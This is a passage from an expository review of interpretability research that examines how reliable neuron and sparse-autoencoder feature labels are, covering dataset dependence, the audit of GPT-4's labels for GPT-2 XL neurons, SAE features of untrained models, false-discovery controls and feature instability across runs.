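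Merging the datasets might not expose the problem. When the team compared each neuron's top ten activations in pairs of datasets, the two ranges of activation overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other, so a merged top ten would show only one of the two patterns.

Separate regions explain why the patterns differ, and the second source, local semantic coherence, explains why there are patterns at all. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbours with something in common. To test this, the team compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours in the full space. The two overlapped more for directions in which annotators had seen a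 pattern (0.026, against 0.010 for the others, on a scale up to 1). The difference is statistically significant overall, but not within either Wikipedia collection, and both values are low. The result supports the explanation but doesn't show that local coherence accounts for most of the patterns.

The illusion persisted when the team left out the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest, and then the farthest 10%. These outliers were another possible cause, since the farthest 1% of Quora questions accounted for 48% of all top-ten places, and a single question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons.

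The third source is the annotators, some of whom saw patterns much more readily than others. Their rates ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

### Concepts that hold in one dataset and concepts that hold in all

The paper distinguishes three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics. If the concept is global, moving in one particular direction from any sentence leads to more and more sentences about mathematics. If it is dataset-level, such a direction exists but works only in the region that one dataset occupies. If it is local, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no single direction leads to more of them.

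To look for the first two kinds, the team used words as stand-ins for concepts. They sorted each collection's sentences by a neuron's activation, split them into five equal groups, and counted how often a word appeared in each. The neuron had a steady trend for that word if the word's frequency either rose or fell at every step from one group to the next. By chance, 1.7% of neuron-word pairs would show such a trend.

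Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of pairs had a steady trend. For any two datasets, only 7% to 11% of pairs had a steady trend in both, and 1.9% had one in all four. The two Wikipedia datasets overlapped the most, at 10.9%. It would therefore be a mistake to treat most of these trends as general facts about a neuron.

Some trends do hold generally. In 1.6% of pairs, the trend ran in the same direction in all four datasets. If the datasets were unrelated, the expected figure would be about 0.06%, the product of their individual rates. The tokens that most often had a steady trend in all four were the quotation mark, "can", "is", "are" and "was", which are much plainer than the topics annotators saw in the top examples, such as military conflict or relationship advice.

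Even if a neuron encodes a global concept, that concept may not be clear from its top examples. A sentence usually involves several concepts, so the top ten sentences may share a different one. A direction may also combine ten concepts, and each of the top ten sentences could illustrate a different one, so a reader would see no pattern.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have not removed the dependence on the dataset. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had language models label and score SAE features on Wikipedia, computer code and two general collections of text. For the small model Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but the scores of individual features changed a great deal. Lasting differences between features explained only about 15% of the variation in detection scores. The team points out that some features may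 specialise in one kind of text, but that cannot easily explain large changes between the two general collections. Scores for Pythia were about as unstable when the team drew new examples from the same collection, so some of the apparent effect of the dataset may be due to chance in sampling. The BERT study has no such control, and its two Wikipedia collections are the closest substitute.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Changing the language or script of the text is a more demanding version of the same test.

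### What the strongest examples leave out

A single dataset can also mislead, because the examples that activate a component most strongly show only a small part of what it does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier, by setting one neuron at a time to zero and recording how the network's accuracy and error changed on each test photograph. On average, the 15 photographs that activated a neuron most, the only ones used in one well-known labelling method, accounted for 0.258% of the neuron's total effect. That is more than eight times their share of the photographs, so strong activations matter more, but nearly all of the effect came from other photographs. The top 10% of photographs accounted for only 31%.

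A neuron's lower activations can also have a different meaning from its highest ones. One ResNet-50 neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, where some neurons have partly separate activation ranges for topics such as business and technology, while in others the ranges overlap.

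The same objection applies to features. In 2024, Anthropic said that an SAE feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet represented the Golden Gate Bridge. Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, estimated by eye from Anthropic's chart that this name fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, and compared using it to calling water "the drowning liquid". Whether this matters depends on the use. Turning the feature up far beyond its normal range made the model talk about the bridge. But an alarm triggered by a "code error" feature would give many false alarms if most of the feature's weaker activations had nothing to do with errors, and raising the threshold would make it miss some real errors.

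A single weak activation changes an SAE's reconstruction only slightly, so a simple count of firings can exaggerate the part that such a name misses. But the ResNet-50 results show that many weaker activations can together outweigh a few strong ones.

Weak activations also carry information. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) asked people and language models to pick out the one text in five that did not activate a feature. The other four activated it to a similar degree. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. People were right 65% of the time overall and 78% on the strongest activations. Language models also did worse on the weakest activations, but still clearly better than chance. In a variant, all five texts activated the feature, four very strongly and one very weakly. Llama 3.1 70B found the weak one 51% of the time, so strong and weak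 examples of the same feature often look different.

Giving the labelling model examples from the whole range of activation strengths can help. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that their model labelled as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, when given only the top examples. With examples from the whole range, the label also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and its detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. But a wider sample can also hide a pattern. For another feature, the top examples led to a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague description of words near prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. Sampling across the range is now common. Kim and colleagues, for example, take five examples from each of four bands of activation strength.

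### Forty features of Gemma 3

Labels based on a few top examples can perform very badly, as an experiment from May 2026 shows. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* tested labels for 40 randomly chosen SAE features of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each label from the feature's five strongest examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tried to use the label to tell the sixth to fifteenth strongest examples from texts that activated other features. The average detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance. They were no better in two variants where the label writer saw machine-written descriptions of the model's activations instead of the examples.

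One feature's label was about the word "Redbubble", the name of a print-on-demand website, and common function words in guides to selling there. The three strongest examples discuss Redbubble, but the fourth looks like an FAQ page from a honey shop, the seventh is a note about a software fix, and the eighth is an encyclopedia-style article about the Indian bandit Veerappan. The label does not fit the fourth example, even though that example was one of the five that the labelling model saw.

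Like Aizi, the author argues that labels written from the top examples miss the long tail of weaker ones, so they were bound to do badly on lower-ranked examples. This probably explains only part of the result. If a feature fires thousands of times, its fifteenth strongest example is still very near the top, where Paulo and colleagues found that such labels work best. Their labels for features of Gemma 2 9B had a median detection score of 0.74, compared with 0.51 for random labels. Either the meaning of Gemma 3's features changes much faster as activation weakens, or something was wrong with the scoring, which the author also considers possible.

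Forty features from one layer of one model are too few to show how common the problem is. They are probably enough to tell an average near chance from one near 0.74, since each method's average is based on about 800 judgments. A greater weakness is that the study had no control, such as labels written from the whole activation range or a few labels that a person had checked by hand. If those had also scored near chance, the test would be at fault. A third score, which compared embeddings of labels and examples, does not show whether the labels or the test were at fault. It barely separated the right examples from the wrong ones, but Paulo and Belrose had used the same embedding model in a related test and got near-chance results for all but the strongest activations, even though people could interpret many of the features.

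## GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and score it by simulation. It was the largest effort of its kind at the time. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the procedure as standard for both neurons and SAE features, so its weaknesses matter for other models too. Seven months after the GPT-2 XL labels were released, Huang and colleagues published an audit of the highest-scoring ones.

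### What OpenAI did and what it claimed

The team ran GPT-2 XL over 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations, each as a list of tokens paired with their activations, and wrote a short description. The team computed the simulation score on other excerpts, usually a mixture of top-activating and random ones.

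OpenAI included the top-activating excerpts because most neurons fire rarely and a small random sample may contain no strong activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the same kind of mixture for this reason, although they consider random text preferable when the sample is large enough. Their scores, like OpenAI's, were much lower on random text alone.

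Bills and colleagues also devised a stricter score. While GPT-2 XL runs, the experimenter replaces the neuron's real activations with the ones GPT-4 predicted from the label and checks how much the output changes. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

`ablation score = 1 − D(predicted activations) / D(mean activation)`

D measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from their original values. The ablation score is 1 if substituting the predicted activations leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than holding the neuron at its average. Computing this score took a lot of compute, so the team relied mostly on the correlation between predicted and real activations, after finding that it tracked the ablation score reasonably well. The ablation score doesn't measure how much the neuron matters,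 because dividing by the effect of the mean activation cancels the size of the neuron's influence.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4's labels were worse than those people wrote. Over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the label accounted for most of the neuron's behaviour on its top-activating text, as judged by GPT-4. OpenAI found most of these neurons not very interesting, and found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not label well. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, and scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models.

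Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) got a similar result in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* when they repeated the procedure on 480 randomly chosen neurons, ten from each layer. GPT-4's labels scored 0.12 on average, with the weaker GPT-3.5 as simulator. Four simpler ways of presenting the excerpts did not significantly change GPT-4's scores, but they helped when GPT-3.5 wrote the labels.

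OpenAI also warned that the labels describe a correlation and might do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. They cover only the inputs that activate a neuron, not its effect on the output. A neuron that fires on full stops, for example, might be preparing the model to write a capital letter or counting sentences. Other researchers later based labels on these output effects.

### Three hundred of the best labels

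The low scores were already known, but it was unclear whether the high ones could be trusted. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6%, and drew a random sample of 300 from them.

For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence using each. It also judged whether the strings from a large corpus that had activated the neuron fit the label. The team checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the incorrect and ambiguous ones.

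On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted their labels (precision), and 50% of the strings on which they fired fitted the label (recall). The mean F1 was 0.56. When the team paired labels with random neurons, F1 was zero, so GPT-4's labels contain information about when these neurons fire, but someone who relied on a label would be wrong very often.

| GPT-4's label | The neuron fired on | It did not fire on | It also fired in a sentence about |
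|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | Wednesday | Thursday | Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| Years, specifically four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 | Revamping a website |
| Color-related words | Violet, pink | Magenta | Someone opening a bakery |
| Reflexive pronouns related to people or entities | Themselves | Herself | Twisting a doorknob |
| Names of mathematicians, scientists and artists (shortened) | Einstein | Stephen Hawking | A software engineer at work |

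The audit counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas GPT-4 wrote its labels from the strongest activations. This difference may explain some of the low recall, since many of the unrelated strings could have activated the neuron only weakly. It can't explain the low precision, because zero is the most lenient threshold for that measure, and even a faint response to "Thursday" would have counted as a success for the label.

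F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, so the score can't be used to pick out the reliable labels among the highest-scoring ones. All 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, however, so this is weak evidence about the full range of scores. Labels scoring 0.9 may still be better on average than labels scoring 0.1.

Some of the errors were systematic. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Among 100 labels whose neurons fired on text the label didn't cover, at least six belonged to neurons that also fired on the opposite of what the label described. One of these neurons had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The team wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "negligible" and "drastic" before "impact", and the neuron responded about as strongly to the large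 changes as to the small ones.

A neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and the days it failed to fire on had no "on" before them. GPT-4's label apparently covered the days in phrases like "on Monday" but left out the preposition. In most cases, though, the strings that activated a neuron without fitting its label had no evident relation to the label but formed a coherent group of their own, as one would expect if the neuron helps to represent several concepts.

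Huang and colleagues also tested whether a label describes several neurons together better than it describes one. For each label, they took the neurons with the most similar labels and trained a linear probe on their activations to predict whether a string fitted the label. As a baseline, they trained probes on randomly chosen neurons.

| Neurons given to the probe | F1, neurons with similar labels | F1, random neurons |
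|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, choosing them by label raises a probe's score by only 0.04 over a random selection, so the rise from 0.60 to 0.73 is weak support for labelling groups. Information about days or colours is apparently spread so widely through a layer that a trained probe can find it almost anywhere. A probe's success is therefore poor evidence for the labels of the neurons it used.

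### How the score missed these errors

Simulation scoring can miss errors of this kind because it seldom tests the inputs on which they occur. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001", five random passages will hardly ever include the "2001" needed to reveal the mistake. Adding more random text would help, but it would take much more computation. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test would need about 3,000 random passages for a 95% chance of including one, and the simulator would have to predict an activation for every token in each. The audit avoids this extra computation because half of the sentences written to fit this label would contain "2001".

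Leo Gao of the OpenAI team found a neuron that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and he was the first on the team to notice that labels tended to be too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a later OpenAI paper, explains that a label covering every instance of "stop" gets a high score under this method because the score depends disproportionately on recall. The label covers all the strong activations, and the texts where it is wrong, such as "bus stop", are too rare in a random sample to lower the score much. The paper adds that this problem gets worse as features become more specific, since a broad label then covers more text on which the feature is inactive.

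Bills and colleagues found a partial remedy. They asked GPT-4 to generate possible counterexamples to its own label, ran GPT-2 XL on them, and had GPT-4 revise the label based on the activations, which raised the scores. The audit's test for precision uses much the same idea, but to grade labels rather than improve them.

Selection probably inflated the best scores too. Each score is based on a few passages, so the top 0.6% of 307,200 scores will include many labels that scored high partly because of which passages were drawn. The replication by Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues is consistent with this. They chose neurons with published scores above 0.35, had GPT-4 label them again with OpenAI's original prompt, and got an average score of 0.23. The weaker simulator may explain part of the drop.

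Their paper also shows how convincing such labels can be. Five of its authors looked at neurons of this kind in OpenAI's online viewer and rated how well each label matched the activations shown. GPT-4's labels from the original prompt averaged 4.37 out of 5.

### Swapping activations between sentences

The second half of the audit tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons for the concepts in their labels. It used interchange interventions, like the swap on "The year after Y is". In these, the model processes one input while a neuron is set to the activation it had on another input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the model then gives the other input's answer.

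Overwriting a single neuron is a severe test because hundreds of others may still encode the original year, so Huang and colleagues also overwrote groups of neurons. They chose six concepts that together cover about 80,000 labels, or 27% of the total, and wrote two tasks for each concept.

| Concept | Share of all labels | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres; say whether one year came before or after another |
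| Verbs | 9% | Put a verb in the past tense; tell transitive from intransitive verbs |
| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital; name the city where a landmark stands |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose "he" or "she"; complete the office a politician held |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choose a verb's tense; name the next day of the week |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Make a verb agree with a noun; make a pronoun agree with a noun |

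Before any intervention, GPT-2 XL answered correctly on at least 30 different strings for each task, so inability to do the task could not explain a failure. The team then made 256 pairs of inputs per task. They overwrote the activations of neurons in the first half of the network at the word in question, such as the name of the country, and those of later neurons at the last token, where the model predicts the answer.

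They compared three ways of choosing which neurons to overwrite. The first chose neurons at random. The second chose those whose labels named the concept, starting with the highest simulation scores. The third ignored labels and chose the neurons whose activations were high on words for the concept and low on other words in the test inputs. For each method, they overwrote the top 1, 6, 12, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of neurons. The three methods are the same at 100%.

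Choosing neurons by activation worked far better than choosing them by GPT-4's labels, which generally worked about as well as choosing at random. The only exception was numbers, where the labels beat random choice but still did far worse than activation. For example, using the labels to find which neurons to edit to change GPT-2 XL's output about capitals would have worked about as well as picking neurons at random.

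The comparison is somewhat unfair to the labels, because the activation method picked its neurons using the test inputs themselves, while GPT-4 had seen only a few excerpts of ordinary text. OpenAI had also said that its labels did not cover effects on the output. But the random neurons had no such advantage, and the success of the activation method shows that relevant neurons existed. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect. That 20% is still 1,280 neurons, and the team found no task in which overwriting a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

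### Labels too vague to fail

Someone had to decide what each label meant before it could be graded in the audit, which is difficult because English is ambiguous. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to". One is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could include pasta, mozzarella, both or neither. Another is for words "related to the prefix 'an'", which might mean words that start with "an" or words with any negative prefix, such as "un" and "in".

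Other labels have the same defect as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". The label "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai" would be consistent with the neuron either firing or not firing on "Paris". In "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", the word "mostly" allows an unstated number of exceptions.

Readers of the 307,200 published labels can't ask what a vague label means, as they could in conversation. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their tests, so their figures come from the clearer cases, and vagueness is a problem in addition to the precision of 0.64.

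They considered a restricted form of English with fixed meanings, but readers would need training to understand it, which defeats the main purpose of using English. This is one reason they suggested a programming language instead. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tried something similar, using an improved version of a method called Neuron to Graph. The method takes a text that activates a feature, cuts words from the beginning to find the shortest ending that still activates it, and then checks which of the remaining tokens could be replaced by any other token. The result is a list of word patterns with blanks, which a computer can check on any amount of text without interpreting them. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. The method captures only very simple patterns, so a low score may mean that the notation is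 too limited to describe a coherent feature.

Some neurons may also be hard to label because, as OpenAI suggested, they represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. For example, a neuron might fire on "if she were", "they insist that he leave" and "God save the King", which all use the subjunctive. A reader who had never heard of the subjunctive would probably conclude that the neuron responds to three unrelated things, and might label it "royalty" if the top examples happened to come from the anthem. A language model may track regularities that nobody has named, and a labelling model that learned its vocabulary from people would then give a wrong or partial label, however many examples it saw.

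This possibility is hard to test, and it can be used to excuse any failed label, since the neuron might be responding to something beyond human vocabulary. The claim gains support only if someone can predict the neuron's activations on new text by other means, such as a formula or a program.

### Were neurons the wrong thing to label?

The most common reply to the audit's results was that no short label can be right for a neuron that helps to represent many concepts. Huang and colleagues suspected that individual neurons were not the best unit to label, and Bills and colleagues had already tried to find better ones. They started with a random combination of neurons in layer 10, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the weights so that its activation matched the label more closely, and then repeated the labelling and adjustment. The resulting combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147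 for the layer's neurons. The higher score is unsurprising because the procedure adjusted each combination to fit its label, and it does not show that the model uses these combinations.

SAEs offered a way to find combinations of neurons without using labels. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023) argued that features are better units of analysis than neurons, and split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. One of its authors rated 162 neurons and features without knowing which were which. The examples came from eleven bands between zero and the maximum activation, so that the ratings would not depend only on the strongest activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not even form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

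The paper also found concepts that no list of neuron labels would have revealed. One feature responded to Hebrew text, which the model represented only through combinations of neurons. The most similar neuron had a correlation of only 0.1 with the feature, and a search found no neuron with Hebrew among its top-activating examples.

This is good evidence that features are easier to label, though it comes from a single rater and a one-layer model. Cunningham and colleagues found higher simulation scores for features than for several alternatives in slightly larger models, but the advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. Some features still scored very low. The first five in one of their dictionaries scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the one with the negative score had the fluent label "actions performed by a subject or object". The comparison also uses OpenAI's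 scoring method, which mixes top-activating and random text. The Anthropic paper points out that for features that rarely fire, such a mixture mainly tests whether the simulator can tell large activations from zero.

More recent work suggests that researchers gave up on neurons too quickly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu (also an author of the 2023 audit) and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, which is as compact as the best result with SAE features. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the output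 of the feed-forward block, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. The set needed there was about 100 times larger.

Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their effect, and the audit's most successful method chose them by activation, so neither relied on labels. Both results suggest that a language model's neurons can be useful units even when their labels are not. Polysemanticity may explain why half of a neuron's firings fell outside its label, but it less easily explains why a "days of the week" neuron did not respond to Thursday.

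## High label scores for features of untrained language models

Labels for SAE features tend to score higher than labels for neurons, which encouraged the view that SAEs recover concepts a model has learned. Testing that view requires a random baseline, like the one Adebayo and colleagues used for saliency maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights and labelled the features in the usual way. These labels often scored about as well as labels for features of trained models.

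### Five versions of Pythia

The team used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model. The first was the ordinary trained model. The second and third had their trained weights replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, though one of them kept the trained embeddings, which turn each token into its starting list of numbers. The fourth was the model before its first training step. The fifth was a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise, so that "tax" would enter the network as a different list of numbers every time it occurred.

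The SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest feature activations on each token (here 32) and set the rest to zero. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and judged the labels by fuzzing. Heap and colleagues report the results as an AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one (0.5 for guessing).

In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and this gap narrowed as the models grew. This may explain why Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studied a single-layer model, found that label scores separated a trained model from a random one quite well. The dictionaries also grew with the models, and Heap and colleagues suspect that features in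 a larger dictionary are more specific and therefore easier to label, whether or not the model is trained.

For four versions of the largest model, the paper prints 16 randomly sampled features, two from each of eight layers. Their averages are rough estimates. Entropy measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens, and is zero if the feature fires on only one token.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Average fuzzing score | Average entropy, layers 0 to 12 | Average entropy, layers 16 to 28 |
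|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Trained weights, noise as input | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Entropy distinguishes the trained model from the random ones, but the label scores do not. In the trained model, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens. One fired on the beginnings of many surnames, and its label scored 0.90. In the random models, features at every depth fired on little more than a single token each. One in layer 28 fired only on the ampersand, and its label got a perfect score.

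Entropy alone is a poor measure of abstraction, since the control has high entropy throughout even though its features follow no pattern that the labels could capture. The informative features have both high entropy and a high label score. Heap and colleagues found such features in the trained model, whereas in the random models the label scores generally fell as entropy rose.

### How a random network can have tidy features

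The paper offers two hypotheses. The first is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose that each token involves only a few of many possible ingredients. Let z be a long list of ingredient amounts, most of them zero, and let the matrix D mix them into a shorter list x. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W then gives

`Wx = W(Dz + noise) = (WD)z + W · noise`

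The features that make up z are the same as before but point in new directions, so an SAE may still find them.

The second hypothesis is that random layers add sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network and found that SAEs could reconstruct the output with fewer active features than they needed for the original vectors. The random network also made unstructured noise almost as easy to reconstruct sparsely as data built from sparse components. The paper does not establish which effect matters more in language models.

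The control suggests that added sparsity is not enough for good labels. Its weights were trained, but its labels scored at chance because no word had a consistent embedding. If a random network always gives "vegetables" the same embedding, an SAE can find a direction for that word, which a labelling model can then name.

### Can the labels still be true?

Heap and colleagues accept that a label such as "ampersand" can be true of a feature in an untrained network, and say that the SAE may be faithfully describing the very simple computation that a random network performs. They object to treating a high average score as evidence of learned computation, but do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more.

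This defence works for the ampersand but not for every label in the paper. In one untrained model, Llama's label for a feature began with "Nouns denoting people who train others". The feature's activation was 13.1 on trainers at a tennis club and 13.0 on Asics trainers, which are shoes. Another feature fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and Llama described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. In both cases Llama's label gave a meaning to a feature that responded only to a string of letters. Anyone who found these labels on a trained model would probably conclude that it had concepts of coaching and authority.

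One way to test the defence on a single label is to compare the label with a list of the tokens on which the feature fires most. If the list predicts the activations as well as the label does, the label's more abstract wording has no support.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, and instead restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. A language model using the labels for this SAE's features could tell activating from non-activating texts 88% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE.

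That near-tie is weaker evidence against SAEs than it appears. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, and the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, was trained without restriction. When the team froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7, so training the encoder does improve the labels.

Another common test picks the single feature that best identifies a concept, such as a review's sentiment or a text's language. Even the SAE with the frozen encoder reached an accuracy of 0.65 on this test, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

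### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists had run into this problem before. In 2009, a team put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests.

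*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" as a name for any case in which a full analysis produces an explanation of a system known to contain nothing that fits it. Its examples include saliency maps, probes and the SAE features of Heap and colleagues. Searching a dictionary for features related to sentiment carries the same risk of false positives as searching the salmon's brain. If none of 32,768 features had anything to do with sentiment, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 1,600 of them. Someone who read only the flagged features' best examples would find plausible explanations for many of them.

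Statisticians usually deal with this by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected items. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this for SAE features with a method called knockoffs. For each feature, the method generates an artificial one, its knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but no direct relationship to the property under study. A classifier takes all the features and knockoffs as input. Each feature's score, W, is its absolute weight in the classifier minus the absolute weight of its knockoff.

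A feature with no real connection to the property is interchangeable with its twin, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the method chooses the lowest threshold t for which

`(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1`

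Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features had an equally strong negative score.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations goes too far. A feature for cooking terms would fail a test about film reviews even if its label were accurate. A real sentiment feature could also fail because the test lacked the power to detect it. The guarantee depends on treating the activations as normally distributed, which is a doubtful approximation for features that are often exactly zero.

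Controlling false discoveries also would not remove the features that Heap and colleagues found. If a feature of an untrained model fires on "terrible", it really does correlate with negative reviews, and more data would only confirm it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards such cases as harder than the original salmon, because the effects are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and compute

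`p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)`

With 100 copies, the lowest possible p is about 0.01. The paper applied this test to probes on every layer of a trained BERT. The probes could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the 100 random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

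A third test used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of a place from its name. The embeddings of Pythia-160M already allowed a fair prediction, with an R² (the share of the variation that the probe explains) of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the later layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones, a difference that only training could explain. The random baseline did not show that the other layers of BERT lack information about sentiment or grammar, since the words themselves carry much of that information.

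The paper argues that a comparison with random networks is a low bar. It describes a more serious problem, which is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, so a method's choice among them is arbitrary. Researchers can check for this with SAEs by training another one and comparing the two.

### Different features from the same activations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each feature with a counterpart in the other SAE and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs and compared only decoder directions. They estimated that features reappear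 about 75% of the time on average. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied k, the number of features that may be active at once.

| Study | Model | Features in the dictionary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% shared by two SAEs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% shared by two SAEs |
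| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% in at least 95% of other runs, 10% in at most 5% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, k = 64 | 8,192 | 64% in all three runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, k = 128 | 8,192 | 56% in all three runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, k = 256 | 8,192 | 3% in all three runs |

The percentages measure slightly different things and come from different models, so they do not give one general rate. All three studies found that features were less stable at higher k. The sharp drop at k = 256 is partly due to features that hardly ever fired, but even among active features, only about 16% were stable.

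Stability also depends on the type of SAE. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared, but it used smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU type, which has a penalty on total activation instead of a fixed k. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed that ReLU SAEs are much more stable, with less than 1% of features unstable, but found that these SAEs reconstructed the model's activations less accurately. More training makes TopK SAEs more stable only up to a point, and about 8% of their features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

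A feature that appears in only one SAE can have a label that scores well. One of Paulo and Belrose's features fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its counterpart in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Labels for shared features still scored higher on average.

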